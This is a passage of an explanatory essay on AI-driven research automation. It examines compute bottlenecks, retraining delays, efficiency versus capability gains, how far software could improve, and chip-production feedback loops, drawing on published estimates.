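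However, these budgets come from companies whose researchers are scarce and expensive. They don't show how well a company with almost unlimited labour could manage with the same number of experiments.

### When labour can replace experiments

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, usually written σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model). Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

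research effort = [*w* × *E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *w*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *E* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, both relative to their starting levels, and *w* is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the Cobb–Douglas formula replaces this one. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises as labour grows, with experiment compute held fixed and given a weight of two thirds, as in the earlier calculations.

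| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.43 |
| 100 times | 16 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.50 |
| 1 million times | 112,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 5.1 | 1.5 |

If σ is 1 or more, extra labour always raises research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling that depends on computing power. The reason is easiest to see when σ is 0.5, because the formula then becomes

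research effort = 1 ÷ (⅔ ÷ *E* + ⅓ ÷ *L*)

As labour grows, the term with *L* shrinks towards zero, so effort can't exceed 1.5 × *E* however much labour is added. Doubling the number of chips would double that limit.

The ceiling can still be high if σ is only slightly below 1. At σ = 0.9, it is 38 times the starting level. With these weights, an eightfold initial speed-up, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, would require σ of at least 0.84, even if researchers working in parallel never duplicated one another's work.

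Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the function implies for growth after full research automation. They hold chips fixed and let the AI workforce grow with software efficiency. There are three cases:

- If σ is above 1, progress eventually accelerates when *r* is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is the earlier threshold of 3 if that weight is one third.
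- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if software improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last case fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers cause an explosion without AI. In their model, a σ below 1 would therefore rule out a lasting software-only explosion, but not a large temporary speed-up.

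### What companies' spending reveals about σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. When computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use 100 times as much computing power per employee if σ is 2, but only about three times as much if σ is 0.5.

They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of computing power, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

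The baseline estimate of σ, which treats raw computing power as the input to research, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). A value that high would make labour a good substitute for computing power.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. It replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

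The factor *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, *x* is 1,000. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

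With the weights used above, a workforce 1,000 times as large would raise research effort about 175-fold under the baseline estimate, but it would not raise it at all if σ were zero.

The two versions disagree because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their use of it so much that wages fell as a share of spending. Economists expect this when one input can easily replace another. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because leading models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them.

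The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power the companies used for research. They assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research and other work took about nine times as much compute as final runs, though the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, because the calculation uses only proportional changes. But changes in the ratio over time could bias both estimates, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be particularly affected. Under their assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show how companies adjust it.

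The baseline estimate is also less stable than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and so implies a ceiling, though a distant one at almost 30 times the starting level. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stays close to or below zero in every check.

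Both estimates also come from a period when computing power per employee was rising fast. Full research automation would sharply reduce computing power per unit of labour, to levels no AI company has tried. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They add that it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs get larger, which is where the two versions differ. The newer *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves bottlenecks in experiment and training compute to future research. The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose could help more than further analysis of past spending.

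### Can AI researchers get by with less computing power?

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, accept that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress but think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. One way is to run small experiments and extrapolate from the results. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. If all experiments could be that small, the computing power for one full-scale run would be enough for more than 1,000 of them.

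The GPT-4 result shows that researchers can predict how a method they have already chosen will perform at a larger scale. Picking the best of many new methods is harder when their advantages grow with scale, as the transformer's did. From small tests, researchers would have learned that the transformer was better than the LSTM, but they would have underestimated its value. A method that helps only in large runs might look worthless in a small test. Researchers could reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes, though they would then run fewer tests.

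Small experiments would also have to keep getting more informative to prevent a ceiling on progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant *x* raises the number of useful experiments but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, *x* would keep rising, and the same chips would support more and more research.

AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could catch bugs and design flaws before a run starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas, and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. They could also analyse every result in depth and compare it with all earlier results, which human researchers rarely have time to do. If half of all runs now fail because of avoidable mistakes, preventing those mistakes would double the number of useful results. Stopping the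 remaining runs halfway would free enough computing power to double the number again.

These savings could produce a large initial speed-up, but each has a limit. Extra checking stops helping once there are no more bugs to catch, and stopping runs early risks missing methods whose advantage appears only after long training. Better ideas about what to test could keep helping for longer, though here too researchers disagree about how valuable superhuman research taste would be.

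Evidence from current AI agents suggests that large amounts of mediocre labour can't replace good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars on AI and chips. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, and it was much less capable than an AI would need to be to fully automate research.

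Eth and Davidson's most important reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the production function, this would remove the ceiling for any value of σ, because each doubling of efficiency would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, and so double research effort.

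The reply works only if experiments at a fixed level of performance stay useful. When efficiency doubles, a company usually trains a better model on the same chips, so a full-scale test of the next idea takes as much computing power as before. If researchers have to work near the frontier, they can't run more tests than before. They may learn little from experiments on a model like GPT-3 about how to improve a far more capable one.

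This benefit is also easy to count twice, because past researchers gained from experiments that needed less computing power too. The earlier calculation, based on staff and chips, gave an *r* of 1.0, or 0.33 after correcting for fixed chips. If efficiency gains also multiplied the number of useful experiments, research effort grew about sixfold a year instead of threefold, and *r* was only 0.6. The correction for fixed chips would then no longer apply, because the number of experiments would keep growing as software improved. But 0.6 is still below 1, and with the Cobb–Douglas formula the two calculations predict exactly the same slowdown. Software that lets the same chips run more experiments can therefore remove a ceiling on research effort without making progress accelerate.

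Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what could happen if better algorithms needed ever more training compute. In their formula, capability depends on algorithm quality, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips, so AI researchers might find better algorithms that nobody could use yet.

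Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works like this. If past methods favoured large runs only because budgets were growing, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

AI researchers could also work on fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which need fewer large experiments. The compute objection mostly doesn't apply to scaffolding improvements, but Ord expects such quick gains to run out unless the underlying model improves too. Eth and Davidson also consider a much more speculative move away from machine learning, towards systems that AI designs directly, without training.

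Limited computing power is unlikely to hold software progress to today's pace, since better-chosen and better-run experiments would get more out of the same chips. Continued acceleration is much harder, because the supply of useful experiments would have to keep growing along with the workforce. The best reason to doubt that it would is that past gains depended on scale, though this is not conclusive.

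### Waiting for the next model to train

Training time could hold back progress even if a company had plenty of computing power for experiments. Suppose every improvement requires a new model trained from scratch, and training takes three months. AI researchers might discover better methods every day, but their own abilities would improve at most four times a year. The pace of progress would then depend on how many discoveries went into each new model. If each model were twice as good as the last, a gain of about a thousandfold would take ten models, or two and a half years. If each were ten times as good, it would take three models, or nine months.

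Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

An intelligence explosion would give companies a strong reason to reverse this trend by shortening training runs. If software progress became ten times faster, the methods used in a three-month run would be as outdated by the end as those used in a 30-month run would be today. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. Suppose runs take two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could cut its next run to about 20 days, a third of the length, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If each run were somewhat shorter than the one before, training time could keep falling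 towards zero.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much this strategy would slow acceleration. He thinks software would have to double very roughly five times before the pace of software progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company would also have to halve its training time. That takes one more doubling of training efficiency, which the company uses to train an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of training a better model. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

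If progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still accelerate with it, but retraining would slow the acceleration more in the fastest scenarios. For example, if the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining would make it double only with every second doubling.

The estimate of 20 per cent assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over research. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which the first AI to automate research has just finished a 100-day training run. The company then uses half its computing power to find better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. After 60 days, each new unit of training is worth four of the original ones. But the AI's total training is worth only 1.6 times what it was at the start, because most of it still comes from the first 100 days.

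The simulations run until AI capability becomes infinite, so the delay as a share of the original time is more informative than the dates. The cases differ in how many times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | After a 100-day first run | After a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
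| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if it begins after a 100-day training run, and about twice as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if runs still take about three months when it begins. However, his simulation lets the company keep training an existing model, whereas a company that had to start each model from scratch would lose the earlier training.

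The earlier example of a thousandfold improvement gives a rough idea of the delay in that case. Suppose a company trains one model after another without a break. Each run uses the best methods known when it starts, and copies of the most recently finished model do the research during the run. As before, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month. The table shows how long the company takes to finish training a model with methods at least 1,000 times as efficient as those it started with.

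| Length of each training run | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.2 months | 21 months |
| One month | 9 months | 24 months |
| Three months | 15 months | 33 months |

Three-month training runs nearly triple the time when *r* is 2 but add only about 60 per cent when *r* is 0.7, because a slower process gains less from quick feedback. One-month runs add three to four months in both cases.

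Shortening training runs from three months to one through efficiency gains would use up about 1.6 doublings of software efficiency. A company could reduce that amount by putting more chips on each run. If final training takes a tenth of its research computing power over a year, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the company could in principle do all of that training in about five weeks by using every research chip at once. It would have to stop its experiments during those weeks, and it would need a way to train one model efficiently on so many chips.

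The delays in the table are probably too long, because not every gain has to wait for a new model. A company can apply better scaffolding, some fine-tuning and many improvements in inference efficiency to the models it already has. If those gains were large enough, AI researchers could become more numerous and more productive while their successor was still training. Otherwise, training would add several months to a fast transition, and closer to a year if runs still took three months.

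## Whether more efficient AI is also more capable AI

After ten doublings of efficiency, AI software needs about a thousandth of the computing power to do the same work. If all ten doublings went into reducing the computing power needed to run a finished model, a company with 100,000 AI researchers could run 100 million, but each would be no more capable than before. To reach superintelligence, the company has to turn at least some of its efficiency gains into greater ability.

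### Copies, speed or a better model

A company can use more efficient software to run more copies of its AI, to make each copy think faster, or to train a more capable model. A more efficient way of running a finished model immediately allows more copies or faster ones, but it doesn't make the model more capable. A better training method can produce a more capable model, because it gives a training run on the same chips more effective compute.

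Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score, by about 15 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which is slightly more than the estimated gain from one tenfold increase. If efficiency gains raise capability as much as extra chips do, a thousandfold efficiency gain would add about 45 points.

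That assumption fails if new methods help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. The index also doesn't show how a model 45 points above the first human-level AI would compare with the best human experts.

### What a millionfold gain might buy

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to express such gains in human terms. He assumes that once AI has fully automated AI research, each further tenfold gain in effective compute brings more copies of the AI, more speed and more ability, all at once. The last two columns of the table show the same rise in ability, measured in two different ways.

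| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Improvement in rank | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3x | 1.25x | 20x | 1.2 |
| 1,000x | About 30x | 2x | 8,000x | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000x | About 1,000x | 4x | About 100 million x | 7.2 |

A software engineer who rises from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best improves tenfold in rank. Greenblatt extends this scale beyond the best human by imagining a choice from several Earths, so a tenfold improvement on the world's best engineer would be the best engineer from ten Earths.

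Davidson and Houlden apply this conversion to a millionfold gain in effective compute, which is about six years of growth at the recent pace, counting both chips and software. Their 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would become 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each would surpass a top human expert by nearly three times as much as a top expert surpasses the median expert at a leading AI company. They assume that the median expert ranks about 1,000th in the world, so reaching first place takes three tenfold improvements in rank, while the conversion gives the AI researchers eight.

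Greenblatt prefers to measure progress in standard deviations rather than rank, because he thinks rank understates progress above the human range. He expects that the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths. He supposes that the first automated researchers are slightly below the best humans, and that a millionfold gain takes them to about 6 standard deviations above the best humans. That lead would be slightly larger than the best person's lead over the median in a profession of two million people, which is about 5 standard deviations.

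By the same measure, a thousandfold gain would put AI about 3 standard deviations above the best human, as far as the best person in this profession is above someone ranked about 50,000th. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a large lead amounts to superintelligence.

Much of the conversion is guesswork. Greenblatt chose one combination of copies, speed and ability that he thought achievable, rather than deriving it from data. The figure of 1.2 standard deviations has some support from tests. On five standardised American exams, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, and he estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. In programming and mathematics contests, OpenAI's models also improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. Other comparisons suggest faster gains, with 2 to 4 standard deviations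 per tenfold increase for the Go program AlphaGo Zero and 2 to 6 from the correlation between human brain size and IQ. None of these comparisons measures research ability above the human level, where the conversion has to apply.

He also extrapolated from the pace of earlier progress. He puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers at about 3 standard deviations. If AI took two years to cross that gap, five more years at the same pace would add 7.5 standard deviations. This is close to the 7.2 in the table, but the two years and the five years are both assumptions, so the agreement is weak support.

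A company could put more of each gain into ability, but Greenblatt gives several reasons not to put all of it there. Some work benefits more from many weaker copies than from a few stronger ones, and companies in a hurry would want smaller models that train quickly. Extra ability may also add little in some fields. In AI research, the best people achieve far more than the median researcher, so he does not expect the returns to ability to disappear as soon as AI passes the human range, though he thinks they could shrink not far beyond it.

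### Two conditions for acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, works out how fast efficiency and capability must each improve for progress to keep accelerating. He defines both terms unusually, with capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and efficiency as the amount of useful work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI that starts writing better code with the same computing power has become more efficient but not more capable. Most of the superhuman ability in Greenblatt's conversion would therefore count as efficiency.

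If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the weak links that hold research back. Let *h* be the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour,

research output ≤ human labour × *h*^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Research output can then reach at most about six times what people would achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent. This limit rises only if AI learns to do more tasks, not if it becomes cheaper.

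If only capability improves, the supply of AI labour limits research. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Even if the AI can do almost every task, the company's research output cannot exceed the work of 2,000 people, because learning new tasks only divides the same amount of AI labour among more tasks.

The condition that *r* exceed 1 therefore becomes two conditions. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both efficiency and the ceiling set by human labour. Whichever grows more slowly determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. In this model, progress can accelerate without AI ever taking over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Researchers could therefore look for signs of an explosion before AI fully automates research.

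Tadepalli divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He estimates capability from the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 in METR's tests. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He estimates from the distribution of task lengths in those tests that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the human-labour ceiling about elevenfold.

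Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

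The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. It depends on only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, as does assuming that no task can make up for another. Making both changes lowers it to 0.54, which is too low for an explosion. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an expert might choose an experiment in ten minutes but need years of experience to choose well.

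Adding experiment compute to the measure of research effort lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. Using only the estimate of inference efficiency, which most closely matches Tadepalli's definition, raises it to 1.36. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, which held in 80 per cent of the simulations, is somewhat more reliable. Both returns are divided by the growth of research effort, so an error in estimating that growth cannot change which return is lower.

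Once research is fully automated, the ceiling set by human labour disappears and only the familiar condition on *r* remains. However, Tadepalli says that analysing this stage properly would need a different model.

### Getting better at AI research and little else

Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those the wider economy needs "broad". Superintelligence requires both, but only narrow abilities feed back into research. AI's ability to improve algorithms could therefore grow at an accelerating pace without AI getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

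This could happen if each gain in efficiency raised broad capability by less than the one before. Suppose the feedback paths add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but every 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. After a thousandfold gain, efficiency grows four times as fast as at the start, but each further gain raises broad capability by an eighth as much. Broad capability therefore grows at half its original pace.

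A shortage of training data in other fields is one possible reason for such a decline. Another is that AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, capability is more likely to accelerate narrowly than broadly. They describe a world in which AI solves old mathematical puzzles and helps discover new materials while progress stays slow in messier fields. They admit that dividing narrow from broad acceleration is a strong simplification, since an AI good enough to design algorithms would be useful for much other work too.

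The benchmark data do not yet show a decline. The ECI has risen by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training compute over many orders of magnitude. But a combined score can keep rising steadily even if AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check.

### Growth spurts

AI research itself may also advance unevenly, in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only some of the algorithms.

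Suppose a company trains a model by having it attempt practice problems, which takes 90 units of computing power, and then adjusting the model, which takes 10. AI keeps finding ways to reduce the computing power needed for the attempts, but not for the adjustment.

| Doublings in the efficiency of generating attempts | Total computing power needed | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest doubling |
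|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 55 | 82 per cent |
| 2 | 32.5 | 69 per cent |
| 3 | 21.3 | 53 per cent |
| 4 | 15.6 | 36 per cent |
| 5 | 12.8 | 22 per cent |

The first doubling of efficiency in generating attempts almost doubles overall efficiency, but the total gain cannot exceed tenfold. The feedback also weakens, because each improvement in generating attempts adds less to the next model's capability. Someone who measured the loop after one or two doublings might find self-sustaining acceleration and wrongly expect it to last.

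Rapid progress can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent of the highest possible efficiency, even a superhuman programmer can only double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further.

If AI mainly makes finished models more efficient to run, a company could gain a huge number of cheap AI researchers that are hardly more capable than before. Cunningham and colleagues also model training and inference separately, and in that version inference efficiency can accelerate alone if cheaper AI labour stops helping researchers find better training methods. METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which an agent quickly used up the improvements it could find, suggests that cheaper AI labour currently does little to improve training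 methods.

### From AI research to other fields

A superhuman AI researcher might not stay narrow for long, because building an AI lawyer or biologist is also AI research. It could work out what data a field lacks, design realistic practice tasks and invent methods that learn from fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to score well on benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn efficiently and keep learning while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Greenblatt assumes a similar spread of ability from the start, with his first automated researchers ranking about 10th in the world at AI research and, after some time to adapt, perhaps 100th in similar professions.

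Slow feedback is a difficulty in some fields. A computer can check a proof in seconds, while a clinical trial or a court case can take years. A better learning method might need fewer trials or cases without shortening any of them. But human experts also learn from limited experience, so slow feedback alone does not prevent an AI from overtaking them. The dispute is largely about how much AI can learn from existing records and simulations, and how much it must learn by acting in the world.

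Researchers could test this by tracking whether equal gains in training efficiency raise performance on hard-to-check work as much as on mathematics and programming. Experts would have to judge the hard-to-check work without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it. A steadily widening performance gap between the two kinds of work would favour the narrow view.

A more direct test would give AI systems that do research a fixed amount of computing power and a field largely missing from their training data. If each generation needed far fewer examples to build a system that matched the field's experts, ability at AI research would be spreading to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend recording which kinds of algorithms AI helps improve most. Gains mainly in kernels and inference would point to a growth spurt, while large gains in how efficiently models learn would make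 a rapid spread to other fields more likely.

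## How far software could improve, and what better and more chips would add

AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of software improvements. No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert, for example. Davidson and Houlden call the best that software could ever do on given hardware its effective limit. The further away this limit is, the more progress an explosion can produce and the longer it can keep accelerating.

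### Measuring the distance from the human brain

Davidson and Houlden measure the distance in powers of ten of training efficiency, and they use human learning as a reference point. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so

lifetime learning = 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Davidson and Houlden then suppose that a company trains the first AI capable of full research automation with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the 10^24 operations a person needs to learn to do the same work, so software could improve by four powers of ten before it learns as efficiently as people do. Since both figures are uncertain, they widen the gap to between two and six powers of ten. The human figure leaves out the evolution that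 shaped how the brain learns, but the AI figure also leaves out the research behind its training algorithm.

Human learning is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which software might do better, with a guess for each:

| Possible gain beyond the brain | Improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
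| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3x to 10x |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly instead of through language | 3x to 10x |

The largest entry comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule is to train on about 20 pieces of text for each parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, its rough equivalent of parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it processes one a second. A much smaller network trained on much more data might therefore reach the same ability with a tiny fraction of the computation. Davidson and Houlden admit that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

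Multiplying all the low guesses gives a gain of about 7,000x, or roughly four powers of ten, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14 powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten because some of the gains may overlap and 14 seemed extremely high. Adding the gap between the first automated researchers and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 powers of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this total with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

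### Is the range too narrow?

One critic of the estimate asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x and not 300x or 3,000,000x, since known physics barely constrains the answer. Davidson agreed that this entry is especially poorly grounded, because it covers all the improvements nobody has specified. He had asked various people how large the gains might be and had others review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely. But he maintained that the estimate still contains some evidence, since readers can check the reasoning for several of the entries.

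He also pointed out that a gain of ten powers of ten would be huge by historical standards. Epoch AI found a hundredfold gain in three years in the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level, but no clear example of a much bigger one. However, that figure measures how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, while the estimate concerns how good a model they could train with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson conceded that this weakens the historical argument. Another critic noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight powers of ten between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas most of his range lies beyond the human brain.

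A higher limit matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the top of the range by a factor of a million, the simulated chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of fitting three years into one hardly changed. The gap between AI and human learning is the more reliable part of the estimate, because researchers can at least try to measure both. The rest supports the view that there is a lot of room for improvement beyond the brain, but not any particular figure.

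### Speeding up first, slowing down later

Progress could slow down long before software reached its limit, because in Davidson and Houlden's model *r* falls steadily to zero as researchers use up the easiest improvements. If *r* starts at *r*₀ and the limit is *N* doublings away, then after *n* doublings

*r* = *r*₀ × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)

Progress stops accelerating when *r* falls to 1, which happens once software has covered a share 1 − 1 ÷ *r*₀ of the distance to its limit. That is halfway if *r*₀ is 2, and a sixth of the way if *r*₀ is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate. If the limit is 12 powers of ten away, software would improve about a millionfold before the slowdown with *r*₀ at 2, but only a hundredfold with *r*₀ at 1.2.

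The table continues the earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and a first doubling of one month. It sets the limit 40 doublings away, or about 12 powers of ten.

| Doublings completed | *r*, starting at 2 | Time for the next doubling | *r*, starting at 1.2 | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 month | 1.2 | 1 month |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7 days | 0.9 | 25 days |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3 days | 0.6 | 2.5 months |
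| 30 | 0.5 | 11 days | 0.3 | 15 years |

When *r* starts at 1.2, the doublings never get much shorter than 24 days, and after 14 of them progress is slower than at the start. By the thirtieth doubling, progress has almost stopped, although software could still become a thousand times as efficient.

AI progress before full research automation also uses up some of the room for software to improve. Davidson and Houlden would have put *r* at 1.7, but they expected software to advance by about three factors of ten by 2030 and subtracted 0.17 for each, which gave 1.2. They stress that the steady decline in *r* is a modelling choice. Acceleration would last longer if research stayed easy until just before the limit, and would end sooner if the best ideas came early.

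### Three loops instead of one

Companies would keep buying chips during an intelligence explosion, and AI could help design and make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI does the work of AI researchers. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print the most advanced ones). In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

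| Loop | Main delay | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, much less for changes such as fine-tuning | About 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many more to print a large stock of chips | About 6 powers of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 5 powers of ten with energy captured on Earth |

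The software figure comes from the same kind of comparison with the brain, but it is based on a larger first training run of 10^29 operations and a single guess that software could become seven powers of ten more efficient than human learning.

About two of the six powers of ten from chip technology are possible with the current type of chip. The rest would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase one bit of information. By Davidson's rough calculation, the brain does about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, slightly more than today's best chips, while the limit would allow about 3 × 10^19. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow even more.

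Energy limits chip production. Capturing all the sun's output in space would raise that limit by another nine powers of ten, but it would require industry far larger than anything on Earth.

New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips grew at the same rate, factories would need about a year to make as many new chips as already existed. A company could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of them.

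Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. Chip research depends more than AI research on specialist knowledge that experienced engineers pass on in person, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

The slower loops may nevertheless be more likely to accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots and factories. If the robots also improve their own designs, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop,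 although innovation has usually more than made up for such shortages.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself dramatically affect economic growth.

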